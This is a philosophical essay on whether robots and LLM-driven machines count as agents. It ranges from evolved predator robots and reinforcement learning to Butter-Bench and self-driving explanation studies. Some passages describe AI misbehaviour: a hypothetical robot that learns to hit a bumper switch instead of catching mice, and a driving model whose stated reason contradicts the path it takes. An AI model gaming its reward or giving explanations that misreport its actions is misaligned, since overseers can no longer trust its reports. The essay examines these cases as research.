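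By generation 13, the prey was racing around the arena while the predator turned on the spot, attacking only when the prey came within a certain range. By generation 20, the prey spun in place and dodged when the predator got close. A predator that missed would make a small circle and attack again, until it happened to hit the prey from the side, where the wheels left no room for sensors. Two generations later, the predators had temporarily lost the ability to avoid walls, which their recent ancestors had not needed because they caught prey so quickly. The prey went back to speeding along the walls, and predators that missed them crashed.

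Floreano and colleagues rewarded the predators only for early contact with the prey. They did not reward getting closer, as an engineer might have, partly because the robots could not measure the distance between them. When they later scored simulated predators by distance as well, the best ones did not stay close to the prey but tended to "wait for the right moment" and then attack.

Some evolved predators turned on the spot while the prey ran off, and they spread because they made contact sooner. This conflicts with the cybernetic idea that purposeful behaviour narrows the gap between the present state and the goal, since the gap grows while the predator turns. The predator need not have had any idea of a right moment to attack. Floreano and colleagues found that it responded to how fast the prey moved across its field of view, which is a clue to distance. Braitenberg warned against overestimating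 a mechanism from its behaviour, and his warning applies here too.

### Strategies that keep coming back

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano simulated a similar contest with 100 predators and 100 prey over 100 generations, and repeated it ten times. A predator scored 1 if it caught the prey and 0 if it did not, and the prey scored the reverse. In every run, each side alternated between two kinds of strategy.

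| Predator's strategy | Prey's strategy | Which side usually does better |
|---|---|---|
| Chase the prey | Stay still, often near a wall | The predator, which can approach from a side without sensors |
| Chase the prey | Keep moving fast | The prey, which is twice as fast |
| Wait, and attack when the prey comes close | Keep moving fast | The predator, because the prey runs into range |
| Wait, and attack when the prey comes close | Stay still, often near a wall | The prey, because the predator never comes |

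When most predators chase, prey that keep moving do best and spread. Predators that wait then have the advantage. This favours prey that stay still, which favours predators that chase. In one run, fast-moving prey appeared at generation 21, died out 15 generations later, and returned at generations 58 and 98. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe a run in which predators backed against a wall and ambushed prey speeding along it, which they call a "spider" strategy.

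In these experiments, the predator population switched from chasing to lying in wait over many generations. Each predator was largely stuck with the strategy encoded in its bits, and none took up waiting after finding that chasing failed. A cat can make the same switch in a single afternoon.

Later work has reduced the cycling. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared four methods in simulation, using robots whose networks had memory of earlier moments. The most successful method, and the only one whose robots improved consistently throughout, trained selected robots against especially difficult opponents. A trained robot then replaced an existing one only if it did better against all 80 opponents in the other population, including those it had not trained against. On a scale where an immediate catch scores 1 and no catch scores 0, this method's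 best predators averaged 0.57 against a mixed group of 40 prey, compared with 0.28 for predators from the simplest method.

Even these predators had weaknesses. One was effective against most prey but spun harmlessly on the spot whenever a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it. It had a memory, but its connections stayed fixed during a trial, and it kept responding the same way. The improved method produces better hunters, but the improvements still happen between one version of a robot and the next.

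### A robot in the car park

In March 2002, the Magna science centre in Rotherham opened an exhibition in which robots hunted for energy. According to The Independent's *It's life, Jim, but not as we know it*, the prey recharged through solar panels under bright white lights, while the predators had to catch prey and drain their batteries. Every so often, the staff would replace the weakest robot's program with one that combined half the "genes" of each of the two robots with the most energy. Noel Sharkey, the Sheffield professor in charge, hoped that the predators would eventually hunt in packs, though he expected them to fight over the prey first.

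Floreano and Nolfi's predators ran on power from a cable, but these predators depended on their prey for energy, as the builders of self-feeding robots had hoped theirs would. People still chose the rule that the robots with the most energy should have offspring, but a predator that caught nothing would have run out of energy under any rule.

Newspapers gave different figures for the number of robots. The Independent's launch report listed five predators and six prey, 11 in total, as did the magazine feature *hard wired for survival*. Higgens (2002), in *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition*, called Gaak "one of 12" but did not give a breakdown. The figure of 11 is therefore more reliable, at least for the opening.

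Gaak, one of the predators, became famous for escaping on 19 June 2002. It was out of the arena, for minor repairs according to *Robot on the run*, and Sharkey left it in a small makeshift paddock for 15 minutes. While he was away, it forced its way out, went down an access slope and left through the front door. A visitor nearly drove over it at the entrance to the car park. *Escape of the Gaak*, on Oxford's politics blog, says the robot crossed the car park to the M1 motorway, and concludes that learning machines are unpredictable. Higgens's report, published the day after the escape, puts Gaak no further away than the car park entrance.

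Higgens wrote that Gaak had made a "bid for freedom". Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film told similar stories about cardboard triangles, and the evidence for Higgens's story is not much better. A robot that keeps moving and turns away from obstacles will probably find a weak point in a makeshift fence eventually. Once outside the fence, Gaak may have followed the slope and the walls, and its infrared sensors may also have responded to daylight from the door. It could have done all this without wanting to leave or representing the building as something one could leave.

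Gaak's exit shows that it could move through a place nobody had prepared for it without anyone steering it. To find out whether it was trying to get out, Sharkey could have put it back in the paddock several times, moved the gap and blocked the slope. If Gaak had found new routes to the door each time, and a robot with random connections had not, this would have been evidence that getting out was its goal. One trip that nobody watched is not enough to tell whether Gaak had that goal or got out by luck. Sharkey's surprise is not evidence of a goal either, because a broken robot can also surprise its maker.

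### What a connection is for

Selection makes it reasonable to ask what an evolved predator's parts are for, even if it doesn't give the predator goals. According to the selected-effects theory, a widely held view in the philosophy of biology, a trait's function is the effect for which selection kept it. Suppose some predators had a strong connection from the left visual unit to the right wheel, and this connection spread because turning towards the prey led to earlier hits. Its function would then be to turn the predator towards prey on its left.

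A function sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet. If the connection breaks, the predator will fail to do what the connection was there to do, whatever anyone now wants from the robot. Jonas argued that when a torpedo misses, only the people who fired it have failed. The theory of functions partly answers him, though people did set up the contest that the predator's ancestors won.

Something can persist because of an effect it has without having that effect as its function. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, mentions a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Nobody would say that the leak is there to poison people. One response, from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, is that only certain processes can give things functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback.

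Something can also have a function without having a goal. A heart that pumps badly is failing at its function, but it is not trying to keep anyone alive, and it is not an agent. According to Butlin, goals belong to whole systems that interact with their surroundings over a series of steps, where what they do at one step affects what they face at the next.

An evolved predator looks more promising than a heart in this respect, because selection was based on how the whole robot performed over a whole trial. We can explain why it waits by saying that waiting helped its ancestors catch prey. But the computer running the contest kept the scores, and the predator has no record of the results of waiting. The population, rather than the individual predator, changed in response to success and failure.

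### A bird and some red pellets

Fred Dretske, who complained that the meaning of a computer's symbols makes no difference to what it does, thought that learning could make the difference. On his theory, as Butlin sets it out, something a system does is an action only if it meets three conditions:

1. The system has internal states of a certain type that are correlated with some feature of its surroundings.
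2. The system learns to produce a certain kind of output when it is in those states.
3. It learns this partly because the states are correlated with that feature.

Imagine a bird that pecks at things as it explores. Its visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in front of it. The pellets taste good, so the bird comes to peck whenever it is in that state. It would not have learned this if the state had occurred at random, because pecking would then rarely have led to food. For Dretske, the state now represents red pellets and amounts to a simple belief that they are there. The belief's content helps explain the pecking, because the state became linked to pecking as a result of what it indicated.

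Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates a distinction behind this theory with a thermostat. A drop in temperature makes the thermostat turn on the heater. It turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because somebody wired it that way. Dretske called the drop in temperature a triggering cause and the wiring job a structuring cause.

This makes the objection from self-movement more precise. Mice trigger the hunting robot's turns and pellets trigger the bird's pecks, so both triggers are external. The structuring causes differ, because an engineer connected the robot's sensors to its wheels, whereas the bird's own experience connected the sight of pellets to pecking. If having its source in the agent means that the agent's own past structured the behaviour, the bird's pecking qualifies but the hunting robot's turning does not. The evolved predator's waiting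 does not qualify either, since the predator inherited it from its ancestors.

Dennett objected that it is not clear why learning has to connect an internal state to behaviour, when evolution or design could make the same connection. The easiest reply is that without the learning condition, too many things would be agents. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heat. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discussed, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer, so it must have some internal state that correlates with the season. Few people would say that thought governs the thermostat or the flowers.

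Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying by itself because it does not explain why learning matters. He suggests adding that an agent must be partly independent of the information that went into its original form, and then grants Dretske the point for the sake of argument. The suggestion has some appeal, because a bird that has learned about red pellets can use information that was not in its genes. But a newly hatched spider can catch its first fly without having learned how, and Dretske's view has the awkward result that this catch is not an action. Anyone who thinks that Frankfurt's spider acts when it walks will probably side with Dennett here.

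Dretske was also inconsistent about machines. His 1988 book discusses learning in artificial networks, but in 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin is surprised by this, and it is hard to see why the two should conflict, since people can build a network without putting into it everything it later learns.

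### The panda and the video game

Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too permissive even with the learning requirement. His example is AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet gave a probability for each category a picture might belong to. An algorithm then used the correct label to adjust AlexNet's connections so that the right answer would be more likely next time.

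After enough training, a certain pattern of activity in AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas and causes it to answer "panda". AlexNet learned to respond to the pattern this way because the pattern correlates with pandas. It therefore meets all three conditions. Yet it isn't pursuing anything, and Butlin thinks it is no more an agent than a heart is.

This kind of training is supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input. In reinforcement learning, the system tries an output and gets a reward, a number that may be positive, negative or zero. This feedback does not include the correct output. The system's output also affects what it faces next, so an output that gets no reward now may be worth producing because it leads to a situation where the rewards are high.

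Butlin contrasts AlexNet with a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari games at a human level. It received the screen's pixels as input and the score as its reward. To do well, it had to learn which moves would put it in a position to score later. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental, meaning that the system produces an output because of what it leads to. He proposes that an agent is something that has learned to respond selectively to its inputs, through a process sensitive to the instrumental value of its outputs.

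Butlin counts a system as an agent only if it meets both parts of this definition. A robot programmed to take an efficient route through a maze produces instrumental outputs, but it did not learn to produce them. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best has learned from rewards, but its choices do not change the situation it faces next.

Floreano and colleagues also built predators that fall between the categories. These predators' connections changed during a trial, according to evolved rules that depended on which units were active together. One predator circled three times while the connections from its camera grew stronger, then drove straight at the prey on the fourth turn. Its own experience had changed it in a way that helped it hunt. But it would have changed in the same way if driving at the prey had always failed, because it received no signal of how well it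 was doing. By Butlin's definition, it had not learned to hunt for the sake of catching anything.

### How hiding becomes worthwhile

Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that is rewarded only later. Suppose the hunting robot has a memory and a learning program. When it senses a mouse across the kitchen, it can either chase the mouse at once or hide behind the cupboard and pounce if the mouse comes close. The robot receives a reward of 10 for a capture and no reward for anything else.

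The program stores a value for each choice, which is an estimate of the reward that will follow from it. After each step, it updates the value of what the robot has just done:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × value of the best next choice − old value)

The learning rate is 0.5, so each update moves the value halfway to its new target. The discount is 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of an immediate one. Hiding and pouncing both start with a value of 0.

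On the first trial, the robot hides. Hiding earns no reward, and the next choice, pouncing, still has a value of 0, so the value of hiding stays at 0. Then the robot pounces and catches the mouse, which ends the trial. There is no next choice to consider, so the value of pouncing rises to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5.

On the second trial, the robot hides again. Hiding still earns nothing, but it now leads to a choice with a value of 5. Its own value therefore rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25. If every pounce succeeds, the values go on rising:

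| Trial | Value of hiding after the trial | Value of pouncing after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

In the long run, the value of pouncing approaches 10 and the value of hiding approaches 9. Suppose the robot already assigns a value of 2 to chasing immediately, because about one chase in five has ended in a capture. At first it hides only when its program makes it try a random action, as such programs usually do occasionally. After the second trial, hiding has a higher value than chasing and becomes the robot's normal choice. The robot hides because hiding has led to captures, even though nobody told it to hide and hiding has never directly earned it a reward.

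If the owner swaps the leads from the original hunting robot's sensors, that robot will steer away from mice for ever. A robot that learned its steering from rewards would stop catching mice too, but the values of its usual turns would then fall, and eventually it would learn to turn the other way. Its failures would affect the robot itself as well as its owner. Neither a marble in a bowl nor a torpedo changes how it responds when its responses stop working.

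Even so, the stored numbers contain no description of a capture. If captures were no longer rewarded, the robot would still hide the next time it sensed a mouse, and would stop only after several unrewarded pounces. Other reinforcement learners store a model of what each action leads to and how much each situation is worth, and use it to look several steps ahead before choosing. Such a robot could stop hiding as soon as its model recorded that captures were worthless. It would also come closer to satisfying critics who say that an agent must represent its goal. Butlin counts both kinds of learner as agents, and notes that he does not use "goal" as psychologists do when they distinguish an animal's goal-directed behaviour from its habits.

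### Who chose the reward?

The robot worked out the means for itself, but a sceptic will object that its end is still derived, because its designer decided that a capture was worth 10. If the designer had made escapes worth 10 instead, the robot would have learned to let mice go.

Floreano and colleagues sometimes claimed too much on this point. *Competitive Co-Evolutionary Robotics*, an early account of the project, argues that evolving robots against each other could lead to machines "capable of setting their own goals". But in the experiments with physical robots, the scoring rule was the same in every generation. The predators could, in a loose sense, develop new intermediate goals, such as keeping their backs to a wall, but they could not change the scoring rule.

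The bird did not choose its reward either. Red pellets taste good to it because of how its ancestors evolved. Dennett's comparison between our genes and the builder of the survival machine therefore applies to rewards as well as goals.

Learning also weakens the link between the designer's purpose and the machine's behaviour. Suppose the designer wants the robot to catch mice but connects the reward to a bumper switch that closes whenever the robot touches anything. The robot may then learn to drive into the fridge, which is easier to hit than a mouse because it stays still. It behaves as one would expect if its goal were to press the switch, a goal nobody wanted it to have. A sceptic can still say that the designer caused this by wiring the reward badly, but it would be odd to attribute all the purpose in the robot's behaviour to a designer who wanted it to catch mice.

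This argument does not show that the robot has anything at stake in pressing the switch. A follower of Jonas will say that the number 10 matters to the robot no more than any other number, since it will not die if it never earns another point. Predators like those at Magna are less open to this objection because they needed their catch to keep running, though a flat battery does not destroy a robot either.

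### A hunter made by lightning

Butlin's definition depends on a robot's history, but Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment suggests that history should not matter. In it, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical duplicate of Davidson, called Swampman. Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, yet it walks and talks just as Davidson would.

Suppose that lightning strikes a scrapyard and assembles a duplicate of the learning robot as it was after its fourth trial, with 6.19 and 9.38 already in its memory. When a mouse appears, the duplicate hides behind the cupboard and then pounces, as the original does. But hiding has never led the duplicate to a capture. By Butlin's definition, the original acts and the duplicate does not, although no test of how they now work could tell them apart.

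Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. One defence of this view separates what a thing does from what it is supposed to do. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, imagines that the duplicate appears while the original man is having a heart attack. The man's heart is malfunctioning because it is failing to do what hearts evolved to do. The same events occur in the duplicate's chest, but evolution gave its pump no function, so it is not malfunctioning. If goals depend on history in the way functions do, the duplicate has no goals either.

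This is convincing about hearts but less so about actions. Ludwig asks you to suppose that someone, perhaps yourself, has existed for only five minutes. We would still explain what this person does by citing reasons. If you became convinced that you had come into existence five minutes ago, you would still think you had reached for a glass of water. Ludwig does not rest his case on this intuition. Defenders of history-based theories reply that theirs is an empirical theory of what beliefs are, not an analysis of how we talk, and that intuitions about such imagined cases should give way to it.

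Lalor looks for a middle position. He agrees that Swampman's states are about nothing when Swampman first appears, but thinks they would soon be about a fly if Swampman followed it with his eyes and waved it away. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander deny that Swampman could even learn in the ordinary way, because learning depends on basic capacities that get their functions from evolution. That seems too strict for the robot from the scrapyard. Once it had caught a few mice by hiding, those captures would keep the value of hiding high, as they do in the original robot.

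One could avoid most of this trouble by defining an agent as anything able to learn from the results of what it does, whether or not it has done so yet. The duplicate would then be an agent as soon as it appeared. Butlin finds this view somewhat attractive but prefers his own for two reasons. He wants an agent's history to supply the standards by which its outputs succeed or fail, and he thinks a theory of agency should rest on an account of what makes an output an action. Engineers sometimes turn off a system's ability to learn once it performs well enough. On the rival view, the system would then stop being an agent, even though it went on working as before, whereas Butlin would still count it as one because its outputs come from what it learned. The human parallel supports Butlin, since a person who could no longer learn anything new because of an illness would still be acting when he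 made a cup of tea.

Butlin's own view is hard to apply to a more ordinary kind of duplicate. Engineers can train one system by supervised learning to copy the behaviour of another that learned from rewards. Butlin says the copy is not an agent, because its training specified what to do in each situation and did not depend on what its outputs led to. But an engineer could instead load the learning robot's stored values into a second robot. Unlike the robot from the scrapyard, this one would hide because hiding had led to captures, though by another robot. Butlin's claim is about particular systems, not the programs they run, so it is unclear whether the second robot's first pounce would count as an action.

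## A robot that is told in words what to catch

Even if the learning robot acts when it hides behind the cupboard, it may not act intentionally in the strong sense, because agents that act that way can give reasons when asked, and nobody can ask this robot why it is hiding. But engineers have connected other robots to large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. People can tell such a robot in ordinary words what to look for and ask it about what it is doing.

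### Looking for the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could steer a small wheeled robot around an office to deliver butter. The robot had a camera, a laser scanner, and software for mapping its surroundings and avoiding obstacles. At each step, the language model received camera pictures, a map with a grid drawn over it, and any messages from people in the office. It then wrote out some reasoning and chose one command, such as driving a certain distance, going to a point on the map, sending a message or waiting. The robot's software turned driving commands into wheel movements, and the next pictures showed the model where the robot had ended up.

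In one task the robot had to find packages near the entrance, and in another the model controlling it had to work out which package was likely to contain butter. OpenAI's GPT-5 took a photograph, moved the robot 20 centimetres closer, and replied that the butter was probably in a paper bag with a sticker about chilling perishables. The other packages were a plain shipping box and a box of soda cans. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 also picked out the paper bag for a closer look, but it wrote "I'm lost! Time to go back to base and get my bearings" after turning the robot too far and overcorrecting.

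Each model tried each task five times. Three people also steered the robot with the same tools, without knowing the layout of the office. The table gives success rates for the three best models and the people.

| Who steered | Find the packages | Pick out the butter | Plan a long route | Wait for pick-up | Whole delivery | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
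| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 95% |

The sixth task was to notice that the person expecting the butter had moved. Every model failed every time, while the people always succeeded.

Newer models do better at controlling robots. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at an object-selection test when it moved a two-armed robot directly in response to what it saw. When it chose from ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded in only 25 per cent of attempts at an easier test. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, a humanoid robot from the company Figure completed 56 per cent of whole household tasks, such as collecting scattered toys, in homes it had never entered.

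Similar robots can also pursue a moving target. *TrackVLA* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which takes in pictures and words and produces movements. In 2023, Google had trained a language model to produce robot movements directly, as Lee (2026) explains in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. TrackVLA receives a description of a person and the video so far from the robot's camera, then works out a series of points for the robot to pass through and produces a forward speed and a turning speed. It succeeds if the robot stays between 1 and 3 metres from the person and keeps facing them.

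The model in *ReferTrack* (2026) picks a person from numbered boxes around the people in view, then plans a path. It succeeded in 89.4 per cent of tests with a single target and 73.3 per cent of those with distracting people nearby. *USS* (2026) reports a harder test on a real legged robot, with two people in black tops who differed only in their trousers. Given a verbal description, the robot succeeded in 9 of 20 trials. When the researchers marked the target with a box instead, it succeeded in 18. The robot could evidently keep up with a person, but it often failed to identify which person the words described.

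### The wrong way to the kitchen

On Davidson's theory, the butter robot approaches the paper bag intentionally only if a desire and a belief cause it to do so in the right way. The candidate desire is the goal of delivering butter, which the model got from its instructions, and the candidate belief is its written conclusion that the butter is in the bag. Many philosophers would deny that these are a real desire and belief. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no current artificial system meets Davidson's standard, because human developers supplied the meanings of its symbols. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) likewise applies the distinction between original and derived intentionality to language models. Dennett's reply also applies here, since he argues that our own minds got their meanings from elsewhere too.

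The causal part of the theory is easier to test. If someone changes the instruction from butter to soda without moving the packages, and the robot now approaches the soda, its goal makes a difference to its movements. The test would not work with only one package in the room. Le Fil Robotique's *RoboFollow* (2026) describes research at Shanghai Jiao Tong University which found that robots can score well without really using their instructions when the scene allows only one possible task.

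One could also tell the model, falsely, that somebody has moved the butter into the shipping box. If the robot then went to the box, it would be responding to something that works like a belief, because the packages would look the same as before.

A robot could pass both tests and still reach its goal by luck. In the route-planning task, the robot could move at most 4 metres at a time, so the models had to plan the trip to the kitchen in stages. They kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, regardless of the walls. As the robot repeatedly failed to reach these points, it sometimes drifted around the corner until it was within 4 metres of the kitchen. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60 per cent score on this task to luck rather than skill.

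Davidson described a human case with the same structure. A man shoots at someone and misses badly, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted this death and caused it, but he does not seem to have killed his victim intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele and Paul Moser suggest that such a result is intentional only if it comes about roughly as the agent planned. By that standard, the robot did not reach the kitchen intentionally. It may still have acted on the way there, just as the man acted when he fired the gun.

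### Asking the robot why

Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. In her example, a man is moving his arms up and down. Why? He is operating a pump. Why? He is pumping water into a house. Why? The water is poisoned, and he wants to kill the people who live there. The answers show how each thing he does is a means to the next. If he had replied that he was not aware he was pumping water, he would not have been pumping it intentionally.

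One can question the butter robot in the same way. It moved forward to get a better view of the packages, it needed the view to find the butter, and it was looking for the butter because someone had asked for it. But a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any movement, even one caused by a loose wheel, so a fluent answer is weak evidence that the robot moved for that reason.

The evidence would be better if the model accepted some descriptions of what it was doing and rejected others. Sharrock and colleagues describe an incident in which a model moved the robot towards some stairs to photograph them and warn people, and drove it over the edge by mistake. If asked, the model could give a reason for approaching the stairs, but it should answer that it had not meant to drive the robot over the edge.

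Anscombe also thought that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves. A student has to look at the board to find out what the teacher is writing, but the teacher does not. The butter robot seems to fail this test, because the model relies on photographs to tell which way the robot is facing. But Anscombe accepted that people may have to look to find out whether they have succeeded, as when the teacher's pen has run dry.

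This knowledge differs from other knowledge in where the mistake lies when thought and movement disagree. Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to correct the list. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record.

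In this respect Claude Opus 4.1 behaved more like the shopper than the detective. When the robot turned too far, the model wrote that it had overshot and needed to swing back, which treats the turn as the mistake. One such remark is weak evidence, since the phrase is common in the text language models learn from. It would be stronger evidence if the model consistently corrected its movements to fit a stated aim, even when restating the aim would be easier.

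### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

For both Davidson and Anscombe, a reason has to be at work in the action, not just supplied afterwards. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, compares two ways of finding out whether something is an agent. We can watch it and interact with it, as a field biologist would with an unfamiliar species, or examine the mechanisms that produce its behaviour, as a physiologist would. Talking to a robot gives evidence of the first kind. Several recent studies look for a closer connection between what models write and what produces their output.

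In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied self-driving models that write an explanation before they produce a path for the car. An explanation may help a model drive well without reflecting how it chose the path. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the model writes that it will change lanes because of the tree. If that is the real reason, the model should stay in its lane when someone edits the tree out of the picture.

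The researchers used about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany and had another AI model judge whether the driving model's explanations fitted the scenes and the paths. When training rewarded only accurate paths, the paths fitted the explanations 59 per cent of the time. When training also rewarded consistent explanations, this rose to 71 per cent, but the paths became slightly less accurate. In a separate test with hazards edited into the pictures, one model wrote that it needed to slow down for a cyclist, then produced a path on which the car sped up.

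Even a perfect match between the explanation and the path would not prove that the explanation guided the path. As Foutter and colleagues point out, a model might choose the path by some other process and write an explanation that happens to suit it. A stricter test is to change the explanation. If it guides the path, replacing "keep to the lane" with "turn right" in the model's text should make the path turn right.

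This kind of mismatch is less likely in the butter robot, because its software carries out whatever command the model chooses. *Do What You Say* (2025) is about robots whose movements can have a different outcome from the one in the model's written plan. But even in the butter robot, the reasons the model writes might not be what led it to choose the command.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests for this by changing one factor in what the model reads and checking whether its decision and explanation both reflect the change. With the butter robot, one could peel the sticker off the paper bag. If GPT-5 still chose the bag just as confidently, the sticker was at most part of its reason. One would have to repeat the test many times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking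 a model to explain a decision may change the decision.

Other research examines whether models have special access to their own workings. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) counts a self-report as introspection only if it matches the model's behaviour and shares a cause with it. Without a shared cause, the match might come from a general idea of how models behave, which an outsider could also have. During training on a decision task, the correlation between one model's choices and its descriptions of them rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe them. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models described their own behaviour more accurately than the descriptions they were trained on did, even after their behaviour had drifted away from those descriptions.

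These results suggest that some models can report on themselves without relying entirely on outside observation. But Anscombe's practical knowledge requires more than an accurate report. The man at the pump is poisoning the household, not just moving his arms, partly because he understands himself to be poisoning it. A model could describe its tendencies accurately even if its description played no such part in what it does.

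People can also be wrong about their reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to prefer the rightmost pair and said they preferred it for its quality. They still chose intentionally and knew they were choosing stockings. When the driving model writes that it will slow down and then speeds up, the problem is more serious, because its words are wrong about what it is doing, not only why.

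### Keeping to a plan

Bratman's claim that intentions settle what desires leave open is clearest in plans for the future. Someone who decides to spend a holiday in Daytona Beach rather than Poughkeepsie can stop comparing the two, even if they seemed equally attractive, and start working out how to carry out the plan, for example by looking for a hotel. To be useful, the plan must survive small changes of mood, fit with the person's other plans and beliefs, and lead them to take the necessary steps.

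One delivery by Claude Opus 4.1 shows something like this. The model wrote to the recipient, Adam, that the robot would return to its dock once he had taken the butter, and then chose the command to wait. Its message apparently determined that choice. By contrast, xAI's Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later, before Adam could confirm that he had taken it, so the robot risked leaving with the butter still on the tray and failing to deliver it.

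The straight routes through walls are a different failure, because the model's plan conflicted with the map in front of it. Claude Opus 4.1's decision to return to base when it was lost is harder to judge. Bratman accepts that people may reconsider a plan when something goes wrong, and getting one's bearings can be a sensible step in a larger plan. But the model never went on to identify which package held the butter, so it seems to have dropped the larger plan.

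One could test whether a robot really has plans by interrupting it halfway to the packages with an irrelevant message and seeing whether it resumes the search. One could also offer it an equally good route and see whether it sticks to the first. If it keeps switching between the two, it has not settled on a route.

The butter robot's plans exist in the text that the model reads before each new choice, much as a forgetful person's plans exist in a diary. If somebody deleted a plan and the model started deliberating afresh, this would show that the plan had been guiding it. But somebody could also insert a plan that the model had never made. If the model followed it just as readily, the text would control the robot without the model distinguishing its own commitments from other people's. The diary's owner might also believe a forged entry, but would probably object on finding out.

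The butter robot could not keep a plan for very long, because Sharrock and colleagues cleared this text between tasks. They cleared it to make the tests fair, and an engineer could easily let the robot keep its records.

### A profile or a threshold

A system that fits one of these accounts well and another badly is hard to classify as simply an agent or not. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) proposes giving such a system an agency profile, which describes how goal-directed and autonomous it is and how far it can affect the world directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons. The table applies these dimensions roughly to three cases.

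| Dimension | The hunting robot | The butter robot | A cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Pursues one target while it can sense it | Pursues many goals, often unreliably | Pursues several goals and switches between them |
| Autonomy | Steers itself by a fixed rule | Chooses the steps of a task that people set | Chooses when and what to hunt |
| Direct impact | Touches mice | Moves about and carries things | Catches prey |
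| Long-term planning | None | Writes plans that last for one task | Some, such as waiting at a mousehole |
| Acting for reasons | No sign of it | Gives reasons that may not be the real ones | Responds to a threat without stating a reason |

The butter robot ranks above the cat in some rows of the profile and below it in others. A single scale from less to more agency would hide this, so the profile is useful for comparison. But it does not establish how much of each quality a thing needs to act at all, and sceptics about the hunting robot disagree with everyone else about that threshold.

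van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, defend a threshold for this reason, arguing that having some agent-like qualities is different from being an agent. On their account, an agent's actions and goals always depend on its surroundings, on the range of things it can do, and on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its actions and goals also change these conditions in turn. It is up to a cat whether to push a glass off the table, though not whether to shed hair, and a cat that has developed a taste for pushing glasses will do it again.

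They conclude that language models are not yet agents, but suggest that extra parts might make them so, such as an architecture that stores a system's experiences and uses them to plan, and a set of tools for acting on the world. The butter robot already has tools, and a lasting memory would be easy to add. If it failed to find Adam at his desk on two deliveries and then, without instructions, began messaging him before it set off, its own history would be shaping what it did. To meet the whole account, its history would have to shape its goals too.

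Others think that more parts of this kind would not be enough. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI lacks even basic agency because, as Jaeger also argues, people set its objectives in advance. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that Barandiaran and Almendros conclude the same about language models by applying the three conditions from Barandiaran's earlier work with Di Paolo and Rohde.

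Longin applies the same conditions but concludes that AI systems satisfy all of them. The disagreement is mainly about whether a system's norms must come from the system itself. Longin accepts a goal that somebody programmed into the system as one of its norms, but then the condition about norms would exclude hardly any machine.

### An octopus's arm

Another view is that people act through AI systems, which are not themselves agents. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, compares these systems to the arms of an octopus, which contain about three fifths of its nervous system. When an octopus fetches an object, the arm's own nerves determine where it bends, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. The arm responds to its surroundings, works without constant direction from the brain, and adapts its movements. These features are much like those Floridi and Sanders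 had proposed as the marks of an artificial agent. Yet the octopus fetches the object, and the arm's movements make sense only as part of what the whole animal is doing.

Figà-Talamanca therefore calls AI systems "responsive and contested scaffolds". A scaffold is a part of someone's surroundings that they use for a purpose. AI systems are responsive because they can change their behaviour somewhat independently of the user, and contested because it can be hard to say who performed the resulting action. On this view, the person who sends the robot for butter is the one who delivers the butter.

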